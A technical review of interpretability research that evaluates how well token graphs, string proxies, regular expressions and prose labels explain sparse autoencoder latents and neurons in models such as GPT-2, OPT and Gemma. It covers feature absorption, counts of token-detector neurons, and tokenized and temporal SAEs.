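At each token, every graph gives a value s for its latent, which is the activation stored at the matching node or zero if nothing matches. Gao and colleagues multiply s by a constant chosen for that latent and replace the true activation a with the result in the SAE's sum. They insert the sum into GPT-2 small at layer 8, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure the model's loss. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better.

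The constant c should bring c·s as close as possible to a. Writing E for an average over a training set of tokens, the mean squared error is

E[(a − cs)²] = E[a²] − 2c·E[sa] + c²·E[s²]

Its slope with respect to c is −2E[sa] + 2c·E[s²]. Setting this to zero gives

c = E[sa] / E[s²]

This is a minimum because the coefficient of c² is positive. The paper describes the scaling as minimising "variance explained", which must be a mistake for unexplained variance.

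The factor also shrinks the predictions of imprecise rules. For a graph with a single pattern and a stored value of 1, E[s²] is the share of tokens that match, and E[sa] is that share times the average true activation on them, so c is the average true activation on matching tokens, with false alarms counted as zeros. If a latent has an activation of 5 whenever it fires, a rule with a precision of 0.97 predicts 4.85 on its matches, while a rule with a precision of 0.06 predicts 0.3.

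Substituting c into the formula gives an error of E[a²] − E[sa]²/E[s²]. If a latent always fires at the same strength, the rule therefore removes a share of E[a²] equal to precision × recall. Given the scores of the two example graphs, that share would be 54% for the pranks-and-puns latent and 0.3% for the numbers latent. A poor rule does little harm in this test, but its latent is effectively missing from the model.

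On GPT-2 small, larger and sparser dictionaries gave a lower loss. Sparser dictionaries reconstruct the model's state less accurately because fewer latents are active, so the better rules more than offset this disadvantage. In the best case, the model running on graphs beat a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current one alone. The 2024 preprint describes this result as explaining more of GPT-2 small than bigrams do. In the 2025 conference version, Gao and colleagues add that the graphs leave most of the SAE's reconstruction unexplained.

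Beating bigrams doesn't prove that the graphs captured much context. Rules that identify only the current token would give the remaining layers everything a bigram model uses, and attention in those layers could then combine information from several tokens. Running the same substitution with the token lookup tables that Foote and colleagues used as a baseline would show how much the graphs' context contributes.

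### High rule scores and good dictionaries

Gao and colleagues give two warnings about reading the scores. One is that dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens, can score well with a trivial rule. For a latent that fires on 90% of tokens, the rule "always fires" has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1. The dictionary with 2,048 latents and 512 active at each token scored well for this reason. Its average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens, and many fire far more often.

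Such a dictionary is no longer very sparse. The state of GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, so an SAE with 512 active latents can reconstruct it well by learning the main directions in which it varies and using them on nearly every token. Gao and colleagues found the resulting latents noticeably less interpretable. A rule that always predicts a firing is less likely to score well on the substitution test, because it doesn't help to predict whether the activation is 2 or 10.

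The other warning is that token-graph scores trade off against two other measures of a dictionary. For the probe measure, the team collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, and recorded how well the best single latent predicted each answer. For ablation sparsity, they set one latent to zero and recorded the change in the model's score for every possible next token, at the current position and later ones. If v is the list of changes, (Σ|v|)² / Σv² is the effective number of scores affected. It equals m when m scores change by the same amount and the rest don't change. Removing a latent affected 10–14% of the scores by this count, compared with 60% for removing one of the 768 numbers directly.

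| Measure | More latents in total | More active at each token | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-graph precision and recall | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Best single latent on 61 tasks | Better | Better | Better |
| Sparsity of ablation effects | Better | Better | Better |

The trends for active latents no longer hold at 512, where the dense solutions appear. Below that, choosing a dictionary by its graph scores would favor few active latents and an early layer, and would give worse results on both of the other measures. This is plausibly because properties such as sentiment have no fixed wording, so a latent that tracks one well is hard to capture in a token graph. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the probe tasks are biased too, because they favor the features that researchers thought to look for.

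Dooms and Wilhelm tried to keep token latents out of the dictionary altogether. They added a lookup table to the SAE with one fixed vector per token, so that the latents no longer had to represent the current token. The new SAEs matched the reconstruction of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents, and fewer than 5% of their latents responded strongly to any single token. In a blind rating of 20 latents per SAE, from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average for TopK SAEs rose from 1.7 to 3.0. The sample is small, but the new dictionary looks better, even though token graphs would probably score worse on it.

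### Later versions of the test

Nobody appears to have repeated the GPT-2 substitution with token graphs on a larger language model. Singh and colleagues made a similar substitution with decision trees in OthelloGPT, and other groups have reused either the graphs or the substitution.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reused the graphs in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*. Their SAE produces one list of latents for each step of a model's written reasoning instead of one for each token. On grade-school maths problems, with an SAE built from the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the graphs' F1 fell from 0.79 at the loosest sparsity setting to 0.61 at a stricter one and 0.53 at the strictest. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found that sparser dictionaries scored higher.

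Yang and colleagues argue that a strict limit forces one latent to represent several ideas. How often the latents fire may also explain part of the result. In their statistics for this SAE, 29% of the latents are active on an average step, so a rule that always predicts a firing would have an average precision of 0.29, compared with 0.001 for a latent that fires on 1 token in 1,000. Scoring this rule at each setting would help separate the two explanations.

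Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, used prose labels instead of token graphs to replace dictionary latents. They trained a transcoder, which is like an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, on one feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active at each token. A language model wrote a label for every latent. Given each label and a text, Llama 3 8B then predicted, on a scale of 0 to 10, how strongly the latent would fire on the last token.

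When Paulo and Belrose put these raw predictions into the model, it did about as badly as a barely trained model. They attribute this to false positives. A simulator that correctly rejected 99% of inactive latents would still switch on about 320 wrong ones at each token, ten times the number that are really active. Their simulator correctly rejected only about 80%, which means more than 6,000 wrong latents at each token.

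To reduce false alarms, they replaced each predicted value with the true activation of the same rank, so that each latent was predicted to be zero about as often as it actually was. This removed most false alarms but also many correct predictions. With all the latents simulated and corrected this way, the loss was about the same as with the layer's output set to zero. This loss matched that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on 10–15% of the data, while the transcoder with its real activations matched a checkpoint trained on about 25%.

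When a label carries no information, Gao and colleagues' least-squares scaling factor shrinks its predictions almost to zero, whereas rank matching keeps them at full strength on the wrong tokens. For a latent that rarely fires, rank matching then makes the squared error about twice what it would be if the latent were set to zero. That fits one of Paulo and Belrose's results, in which simulating a random selection of latents hurt the model more than zeroing them. But the simulated layer did better than the zero baseline when the match to the true distribution was more exact.

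The two experiments don't show whether graphs or prose labels work better, because they used different models and baselines, and because removing one layer's contribution does far less damage than removing the whole state. Graphs clearly take less compute than prose labels. Paulo and Belrose needed 327 million predictions from Llama to test 10,000 prompts.

Some newer work drops the per-latent explanation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) evaluates latents from their activations, for example by testing whether a judge can spot the text that doesn't belong among texts that activate a latent. This avoids the computation needed for simulation, but it produces no rule to substitute into the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic train one language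 model to describe an entire internal state in prose and another to rebuild the state from the description. The rebuilt states explain 60–80% of the variance, although the descriptions sometimes include false details, such as a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The describing model needs the real state as its input, so unlike a token graph, it can't predict a unit's activation from the text alone.

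## Hand-written string rules for single latents

N2G builds its rules automatically from a unit's firings. A researcher can also look at a few firings, guess what the unit detects, and write a short program that checks text for it. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic did this for four of the 4,096 latents in a dictionary for a one-layer language model. The latents respond to Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, which encodes binary data using a set of 64 ordinary characters. The team compared each latent with its program, which they call a proxy, across all activations, including the weak firings that the tests of N2G leave out.

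These comparisons treat the string rule as ground truth and score the latent against it. Specificity is the share of the latent's firings on which the rule holds, and sensitivity is the share of the rule's matches on which the latent fires. Papers that treat a latent as a classifier call these precision and recall, respectively. Token graphs are instead scored against the neuron's activations, so specificity is the graph's recall and sensitivity is its precision.

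### A proxy based on likelihood ratios

The proxy gives a number for a string s:

score = log [P(s | context) / P(s)]

P(s | context) is the probability of the string in a context such as random DNA, and P(s) is its probability in the training data as a whole. A positive score means the string is more likely in DNA than in general text. Bricken and colleagues use a logarithm because a latent in a one-layer model adds almost directly to the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities, so they expected training to make such latents track log-likelihoods.

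P(s) is the product of the overall frequencies of the string's tokens, while P(s | context) is the product of its characters' probabilities. In random base64, each of the 64 characters has probability 1/64, and any other character gets 10⁻¹⁰. In random DNA, A, T, C and G each have probability 1/4. A latent's activation can depend on earlier tokens, so the proxy for a token is the highest score of any stretch of text that ends at that token. The DNA proxy considers only stretches of at least two tokens, because a token such as *CAT* also occurs in other text.

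Suppose the tokenizer splits "TGGAGT" into *TGG* and *AGT*, and each makes up one in a million training tokens. Then

P(s | DNA) = (1/4)⁶ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴

P(s) = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹²

score = ln(2.4 × 10⁸) ≈ 19.3

Each token contributes about 9.7. If the letters are written as "TGG AGT" and the space gets a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the score drops by 23, to −3.7. Each additional triplet lowers the score further, because it adds 9.7 and its space subtracts 23. Bricken and colleagues found that the latent fired on "TGG AGT" while the proxy stayed off.

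The ratio matters most for base64. A regular expression for the 64 characters would match nearly every English word, but the proxy gives ordinary words low scores because they are common as tokens. If *weather* makes up one in a million tokens, its score is ln(64⁻⁷/10⁻⁶), or about −15. A string of unrelated single characters, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, gains 2.7 per character. The proxy therefore also matches hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F, even though the dictionary has a separate latent for them.

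### Characters split into bytes

Arabic and Hebrew look easier, because Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, puts each script in blocks of its own. Bricken and colleagues rewrite P(s | Arabic) with Bayes' rule as P(Arabic | s)·P(s)/P(Arabic). P(s) then cancels:

score = log [P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)]

When every character in the string comes from an Arabic block, P(Arabic | s) is 1. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so the score is ln(1/0.0013), or about 6.6, however long the string is. A single character from outside the blocks lowers P(Arabic | s) to 10⁻¹⁰ and the score to about −16. Spaces and most punctuation count as outside characters, even within an Arabic sentence. The Hebrew proxy has the same weakness, and many of the Hebrew latent's strong firings that break the rule seem to be on such characters.

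A list of Arabic characters still isn't enough, because the model reads tokens, and the tokenizer splits many non-Latin characters into bytes. The letter ث becomes two tokens, \xd8 and \xab. Neither is a complete character, so neither belongs to a Unicode block. The byte \xab is also the last byte of the Cyrillic letter Ы and the quotation mark «, so it doesn't identify a script by itself.

For such fragments, Bricken and colleagues sample occurrences of the token and use the share that come from Arabic text. The proxy can still be positive on text that isn't Arabic. If 2% of \xab tokens were Arabic, the token alone would score ln(0.02/0.0013), or about 2.7. Because the proxy takes the best-scoring stretch, it would be positive even when the previous byte was Cyrillic.

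The main Arabic latent typically fires only on the last token of a character split into byte tokens, and another latent fires on the first. A rule that marks both tokens as Arabic therefore usually records a miss for the main latent on the first token. Hebrew also has a second latent, which fires on \xd7, the first byte of most Hebrew characters.

### The four latents against their rules

The table also gives each latent's correlation with its closest counterpart in a second model, which Bricken and colleagues trained on the same data from a different random start.

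| Latent | Specificity | Correlation with the proxy | Correlation with its counterpart | Closest single neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 25% when barely active, 98% above an activation of 5 | 0.74 | 0.91 | Responds to a mix of non-English languages, with very little Arabic |
| DNA | All ten sampled examples above 6 are DNA; many weaker firings fall outside the rule | 0.80 | 0.92 | DNA is a tiny part of what activates it |
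| Base64 | Quite specific, judging by examples from each level | 0.38 | 0.85 | Correlation of 0.18 with the latent |
| Hebrew | High for strong firings; weak ones include other scripts | 0.55 | 0.92 | Correlation of 0.10 with the latent |

Over all activation levels, 81% of the Arabic latent's firings are on Arabic script. For its weakest firings the figure is 25%, which is still about 190 times the share of Arabic in the training data. Weak firings affect the model's predictions less, and most of the latent's total activation comes from Arabic text.

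When the DNA latent and its string rule disagree, the rule is often wrong. Bricken and colleagues examined a sample of disagreements, and in all but two the latent had correctly detected DNA that didn't fit the strict A-T-C-G rule. The latent also fires on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the sequence starts, but it can miss the first few tokens of a sequence.

The base64 rule explains about 14% of the variance in the latent's activation, while the counterpart latent in a separately trained model explains about 72% (both figures are squared correlations). The rule's low correlation is therefore not due to noise in the latent. Much of what the rule misses is regular behaviour that a better rule could in principle describe.

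The comparison with neurons is less direct, because the figures of 0.18 and 0.10 measure how closely a neuron tracks the latent, and the neuron's agreement with the string rule could be higher or lower. The figures still show that the latent isn't just a copy of a neuron. The same neuron is closest to both the Hebrew and Arabic latents. The team searched every neuron's 20 strongest examples for Arabic and found one Arabic example, in one neuron.

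### One rule, several latents

For all four latents, specificity is easier to defend than sensitivity, partly because researchers guess the rule from texts on which the latent fires. A rule that fits those texts will usually hold when the latent fires, but the texts don't show where the rule holds and the latent doesn't fire.

The dictionary also tends to split one context among several latents. In the random examples Bricken and colleagues inspected, the main Arabic latent missed the prefix ال (*al-*, "the") five times, and each time another Arabic latent fired instead.

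The latents for base64 split as the dictionary grows. A dictionary of 512 latents has one for base64, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. A dictionary of 4,096 has three, which together seem to cover the same tokens, and a dictionary of 16,384 has many more. Of the three, one fires more on letters and another fires more on digits. This distinction helps the model predict the next token. The tokenizer merges two neighbouring digits into a single token, so the token after a lone digit can't begin with a digit.

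The third latent had no obvious rule until the team noticed that it responds strongly to the token *ICAgICAg*, which is base64 for six spaces. The examples that activate it most strongly all contain base64 that decodes to readable text, while those for the other two latents contain none. A list of permitted characters can't identify such strings, so a program that tests for them has to find where each group of four characters begins and decode the groups.

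A rule for "any base64" will therefore score worse against each latent as the dictionary grows, even if the latents together cover base64 perfectly. Scoring the rule against the three latents combined would show how much of the missing sensitivity comes from base64 being split among them.

Anthropic researchers reported the same problem in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in a July 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread. They had Claude rate text snippets for relevance to topics such as neuroscience and transit infrastructure. The latent they had earlier presented for each topic didn't fire anywhere in most of the snippets rated most relevant. Other latents, including one that fires very close to the word *brain*, fired in some of the snippets it missed, but the team couldn't account for every clear instance of a topic this way.

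### Regular expressions for codes and neurons

Bricken and colleagues didn't use the string rules to score neurons by correlation, but in *Codebook Features*, from the same month, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) tested neurons and learned units on the same regular expressions. They fine-tuned language models so that each attention head's output had to be a sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a fixed list. A code is either on or off at each token, so it needs no firing threshold.

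The researchers picked codes whose behaviour looked simple and wrote a regular expression for each, such as `2\d\d\d` for a code that fires on years beginning with 2. Using the expression as ground truth, they measured the code's precision and recall. They then set the threshold of every neuron in the network so that its recall matched the code's, since a neuron could otherwise gain precision just by firing less, and kept the neuron with the highest precision. On average, the codes' precision was over 30% higher than that of the best neurons.

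Tamkin and colleagues call this experiment preliminary and name two problems. The expressions are incomplete (the one for countries leaves out some countries and spellings), so true precision is probably higher for both codes and neurons. They also wrote the expressions to fit codes that already looked interpretable, which favours the codes. They argue that the exhaustive search for the best neuron partly offsets this advantage. The number of neurons searched must be far smaller than the 410 million the paper reports, which is the model's parameter count.

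A string rule can also fail when a code activates one word away from its concept. In a model trained on children's stories, a code for fighting activates on *the* but not on the adjacent *quarrel*. A regular expression that matches words about fighting would be wrong on both tokens.

The same paper also tests codes on a task where the true rule is known exactly. A small model learned to continue sequences of two-digit numbers generated by an artificial machine with 100 states. Codes identified the current state with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons at the same recall. The advantage of codes therefore doesn't depend on flawed regular expressions, at least on this artificial task. On real text, codes lowered the 24-layer Wikipedia model's next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the same as that of a model less than half its size.

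### Words that break a first-letter rule

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, labelled words by their first letter, a rule that is correct for every word. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the letter from the model's internal state. For each letter, they took the SAE latent whose direction was closest to the probe's and tested how well it classified words by that letter.

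No SAE matched the probes. SAEs with few active latents per token tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, and those with many active latents showed the reverse.

One latent in layer 3 had an F1 of 0.81 for "starts with S", but it did not fire on *short*. A second latent, which fires on variants of that word, did. The second latent's direction had about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the S probe, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's state. Switching it off hurt the model's spelling of *short* far more than switching off any other latent. That effect disappeared when the team first removed the probe's direction from the second latent. The model was therefore still using the first letter of *short*, but the information came from a latent that a reader would label "short".

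Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to the SAE's sparsity penalty. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for *short*. An SAE can rebuild p + c with two latents, each with an activation of 1, or with a single latent whose direction is p + c. Both give the same sum, but the penalty is half as large with the single latent.

In the team's toy model, p occurs on 25% of inputs and c on 5%, always together with p. If δ is the share of p that the *short* latent takes over, the average penalty is

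0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 − δ)

This falls from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, while reconstruction stays perfect. Training therefore pushes δ towards 1. When the strength of p varied in the toy model, absorption was only partial, and the presence of *short* reduced the S latent's activation from 1.00 to 0.22. That still counts as firing if any non-zero activation counts, but it is below N2G's threshold of half the maximum.

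Absorption is harder to capture with string rules than an ordinary split. In one layer-0 dictionary, "starts with L" has two latents, one for *l* and one for *L*, and each has a simple rule. The S latent needs a rule like "starts with S, but isn't *short*", with exceptions for any other absorbed words. A decision tree can express this with NOT, and some rules for attention heads also require a token to be absent. But a word's spelling isn't enough to identify it as an exception, so someone has to find the exceptions by testing.

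To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues find words that the probe classifies correctly but that none of the letter's main latents fire on. They count an absorption when one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of the word and its direction is at least slightly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, and wider and sparser dictionaries had more. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure excludes partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, where attention has already moved the spelling information to a later token.

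### Absorption tests in 2025 and 2026

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned the first-letter test into a standard benchmark that works at every layer and applied it to more than 200 SAEs. This version covers absorption by several latents at once and partial absorption, in which the main latent still fires but more weakly (*Feature Hedging*, 2025). Absorption worsened as dictionary size increased for every design tested, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow latents together in nested dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues caution that such tests cover only the few concepts for which reliable labels exist. They also found quite different patterns on the much smaller Pythia-160M, probably because it represents spelling less robustly.

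First letters were still the usual test in 2026, but thresholds varied. *Tree SAE* (2026) accepts a latent as representing a letter if its F1 is above 0.4. A latent with a precision and recall of 0.41 would pass, although most of its firings would be on words that begin with other letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead applies its threshold to a probe on the model's state, averaging only over letters that the probe detects with an F1 above 0.6. The paper also measures how much of the probe's direction comes from the main latents and how much from others, and it extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

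A latent can miss words for reasons other than absorption. A latent in a ReLU SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary in the space of internal states. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that a single latent can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates all the concept's examples from everything else. Otherwise, even the best latent misses some of the right words or fires on some wrong ones. Attributing low recall to absorption therefore requires a follow-up test.

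*HiPACE* (2026) tries to predict when absorption will happen by working out when it is the more efficient way to encode a family such as *fruit* with its members *apple*, *banana* and *pear*. It tests the prediction on word families from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It chooses its metric on one set of families, runs the final test on another, and uses random groups of words as a control. Its absorption rates aren't comparable with those from the first-letter work, because the two use the word differently. In *HiPACE*, absorption means that the dictionary represents the whole family with one shared direction and loses the differences between its members. In the first-letter work, it means that the specific latent remains but the general one fails to fire on some inputs it should cover.

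### Choosing latents that have a rule

Bricken and colleagues say they "cherry-picked" their four latents because the contexts were easy to define in code. They add that a proxy for most of their other latents, such as one for text about fantasy games, would be difficult to write, though a semantic regex could cover that case. The four make up about 0.1% of the 3,636 latents left in the dictionary after the team excluded those that never or almost never fire. Their good scores don't show how many of the others have a string rule.

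Tamkin and colleagues selected their codes in the same way. Chanin and colleagues chose the rule first, so they did not fit it to a latent, but they then searched a dictionary of 16,000 or 65,000 latents for the best match to each of the 26 letters. A large dictionary could pass that test even if hardly any of its other latents followed a string rule. To estimate how common such rules are, researchers have to test every unit in a layer, or a random sample, and count the failures too.

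## Counts of units that respond to single tokens and short phrases

Several groups have counted rule-like units, each applying one test to every unit in a model, a layer or a sample. Their results range from about 0.1% to more than 75% of units, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests.

### Token detectors in OPT

Voita and colleagues tested the neurons of Meta's OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it fires at least 95% of the time on each token in a list, and if those tokens account for at least 95% of its firings. Five or fewer of the tokens must be enough to meet the second condition, but the list can be longer if the extra tokens are rare. They excluded the marker that opens each text, because many neurons fire mostly on it. One neuron in layer 10 of the largest model detects seven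 tokens, all of them forms or fragments of *school*.

The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of the neurons in its 64 layers of 36,864 each. Together they detect more than 10,000 tokens, roughly a fifth of the vocabulary, but no single layer detects more than about 1,500. Each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it don't, and Voita and colleagues conclude that different layers cover different parts of the vocabulary. In the smaller models the number of detectors rises over the early layers and then falls, while models with 13 billion parameters or more have many detectors from the first layer.

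Voita and colleagues looked for detectors in the first half of each network, where many neurons never fire. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons stayed at zero on over 20 million tokens of varied text. They suggest that early layers mostly process words and short phrases, which are few enough that a large model can have separate neurons for many of them. Later layers, they suggest, process meanings, which far outnumber the neurons.

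The percentage of neurons that are detectors depends on whether silent neurons are counted. In a layer where 70% of neurons are silent, detectors that make up 1% of all neurons make up 3.3% of the live ones. Some silent neurons may also be detectors for very rare tokens. A token that occurs once in 50 million tokens would be missing from a 20-million-token sample about two thirds of the time.

Results for two- and three-token phrases follow the same pattern, with a wider gap between small and large models. The model with 350 million parameters is an exception, since it has no silent neurons and its neurons are not comparably concentrated on a few tokens. It normalises activations after each attention and feed-forward block, while the other models do so before. Voita and colleagues think this explains the difference. If so, the number of rule-like neurons depends on design details as well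 as on model size.

### Neurons that follow position

Some OPT neurons respond to where a token is, almost regardless of what it is. Voita and colleagues find them with mutual information, which measures how much a token's position reveals about whether the neuron fires:

I = (1/T) Σ [f(p)·log(f(p)/f) + (1 − f(p))·log((1 − f(p))/(1 − f))]

Here f(p) is the neuron's firing rate at position p, f is its overall rate, and the sum runs over all T = 2,048 positions. Neurons that score above 0.05 count as positional.

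With natural logarithms, a neuron that always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second scores 0.69. A neuron that fires on two thirds of tokens in the first half and one third in the second scores 0.057, which also passes the threshold, even though position alone would predict its firing poorly. Voita and colleagues therefore sort the neurons further. Neurons of the strictest types are fully on in some ranges of positions and fully off in others. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten such neurons have the same pattern of ranges, each shifted by a different amount, so together they cover every position and none is redundant.

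The rule for these neurons is short and explicit, but no list of tokens or n-grams can express it. In models below 6.7 billion parameters, most positional neurons alternate between on and off over ranges of positions. The larger models have no alternating neurons, and their positional neurons follow looser patterns. The team also trained two 125-million-parameter models from scratch, one with a built-in signal for position and one without. The model without the signal still developed positional neurons, but none that alternated. In the model with the signal, alternating neurons appeared only late in training.

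### Neuron families in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues wrote rules for many more properties than token and position, but they selected the neurons first. For each neuron in a GPT-2 model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of four copies trained from different random starts. They averaged the four correlations, subtracted the average for random mixtures of neurons, and kept the neuron if the difference was above 0.5. They kept 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, or about 1.3%, and 4.2% of those in GPT-2 small.

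The team looked through many of these neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred yes-or-no tests, such as "all capitals" or "contains a digit", and scored each test by the variance it explained. Grammatical labels came from spaCy, a language-processing program.

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where or how often |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
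| Alphabet | A single letter, and more weakly tokens that begin with it | 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous-token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Most often layers 4–6 |
| Position | Place in the text | Layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | No particular layers |
| Context | A topic, a language or a type of text | Examples include neurons for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America |

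Unigram neurons were the most common type. The team found the previous-token family after noticing one neuron that seemed to depend only on the preceding token. They reran the unigram tests with every label shifted forward one token and found many more such neurons, which a test of the current token alone would have missed.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the families qualitatively and don't tabulate variance explained or membership for each. A single yes-or-no test would also explain only part of the variance of some perfectly regular neurons. Suppose an alphabet neuron's activation is 4 on the letter *s* alone (0.2% of tokens), 1 on other tokens that begin with *s* (4% of tokens), and 0 on all other tokens. "Begins with *s*" then explains 75% of its variance and "is the letter *s*" explains 45%, but the two together explain all of it.

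Context neurons are the hardest to test, because no program can label every topic. The team used the source of each text and a set of hand-labelled topics, and they say this leaves many interpretable neurons undiscovered. Many unigram neurons have near-duplicates that differ, for example, in whether they respond to *an* as a word, at the start of *anagram* or in the middle of *Gigantism*.

The families are weak evidence about the other 98.7% of neurons in GPT-2 medium. Neurons that recur between training runs are usually inactive and occasionally activate very strongly, as expected of neurons with narrow triggers. The activations of the rest tend to follow a bell curve, so a smaller share of them probably have a simple rule. The literature covered here includes no results from the same tests on a random sample of these other neurons.

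### Latents that fire on a lone token

Dooms and Wilhelm fed GPT-2 small every token in its vocabulary by itself, preceded only by the start-of-text marker, and recorded which latents fired in a widely used public dictionary for layer 8. Of the latents, 76% fired on at least one token. For 39% of those, the token that activated the latent most strongly correctly predicted what it fires on in longer text, and for 66% at least one token did. These groups make up about 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary.

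The 76% is easy to overinterpret, because a latent has to fire on only one of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary to be counted. A latent that fired at random on 1 lone token in 35,000 would have a 76% chance of being counted. The other two figures are better evidence, because they compare the response to a lone token with behaviour in ordinary text.

Dooms and Wilhelm also tested the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens and found that a minority of latents responded to none of them. On examination, these latents looked more semantic to them. In their longer online account, about 24% of latents respond to no short n-gram, but the paper gives that figure for latents that respond to no single token. They estimate that 35–45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% mainly reconstruct common two-token phrases, and these groups must overlap because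 phrases are made of tokens.

They also went through the first 21 latents by hand. Nine respond to one word or fragment, such as *told* or *recipe*. Four respond to a small set of words, such as *solved*, *addressed* and *resolved*, and three to a set of two-token phrases. The other five seem to need more context or have no clear pattern.

A token with nothing before it is an unusual input. In real text, attention has added information from earlier words by layer 8, but here it has only the opening marker to draw on. The marker keeps the token out of the first position, where GPT-2's state is abnormally large, but the second position is still unusual. Dooms and Wilhelm acknowledge that a latent may respond to lone tokens, or fail to, because it is sensitive to position. This could make the count too high or too low. A third of the latents that fired on a lone token showed no match at all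 in longer text.

A stricter definition gives a much smaller count. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined 3.9 million latents from six models, including the same public set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small. A latent passed if its second-strongest activation was at most 70% of its strongest, at least 60% of its 20 strongest activations fell on the same word, and the token started a word. Only 364 latents in GPT-2 small passed, and 91% of them were in layer 0. That leaves about 33 in the other eleven layers combined, while Dooms and Wilhelm's test picks out more than 18,000 in layer 8 alone.

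The first requirement is odd because it may exclude some of the clearest single-token latents. If a latent fires equally strongly every time *told* appears, its two highest activations are about the same, so it fails the test.

### A lookup table for the current token

Dooms and Wilhelm attribute the token-like latents to the training data, which is dominated by common tokens and phrases. About 2,000 n-grams are more than a million times as frequent as an arbitrary one. The state at a token also tends to resemble the state that the same token produces alone. Across roughly 38,000 prompts and several models, the single token whose state matched most closely was the prompt's own last token more than 20% of the time at every layer. An SAE can therefore reduce its error substantially by memorising common tokens.

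The lookup table in their tokenized SAE takes over the memorising, with one learned vector w(t) for each token t in the vocabulary:

x ≈ b + w(t) + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Each w(t) starts as half of the state that the token produces alone, and training adjusts it from there.

The tokenized SAEs had far fewer single-token latents than ordinary ones and reached the ordinary SAEs' final reconstruction quality six to ten times faster. In Pythia 1.4B, a larger open model, replacing the state at layer 12 with an ordinary SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for a tokenized SAE. The increases were 8.1% and 5.5% at layer 16, and 15.5% and 12.1% at layer 20. These SAEs had only short training runs.

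One drawback of tokenized SAEs is that more latents never fire, between 10% and 50% of them in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2. Another objection, raised in the comments on the online account, was that an ordinary SAE with about 50,000 extra latents might do just as well, since the table adds about that many vectors to a dictionary of 12,288 latents. Dooms and Wilhelm answered that a tokenized SAE with about 6,000 latents beat an ordinary one with about 49,000. The comparison is roughly fair, but the larger SAE was still improving faster when training stopped.

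They had earlier tried also removing the token's direction from the latents' input, which made the latents harder to interpret. For instance, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge normally fires on *Golden*, *Gate* and *Bridge* when the context is right. Without information about the current token, such latents tended not to fire directly on those words. Even a latent that depends on context may therefore need information about the current token, so token dependence alone doesn't make a latent trivial.

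### The model or the training objective

If dictionaries are full of token-like latents, either the model works largely with tokens or the SAE's training favours them. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) argues for the second explanation. It holds that language models do represent topics and meanings, but that SAEs fail to capture these because they treat each token as a separate example, even though a topic normally lasts for many tokens.

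Their SAE reserves 20% of its latents for high-level content. This group has to reconstruct as much of the state as it can alone, and the other 80% fill in the rest. A further training term pushes the high-level group to behave similarly on adjacent tokens:

loss = −log [exp(s(z, z′)) / Σ exp(s(z, z″))]

Here z is the list of high-level activations at a token, z′ is the list at the previous token, and s is their cosine similarity. The sum runs over previous-token lists from every text in the batch, including z′. The loss is low when neighbouring tokens have similar activations and different texts have different ones. Without the second condition, the SAE could keep the loss low by giving every text the same activations. The loss uses no labels for topic or meaning.

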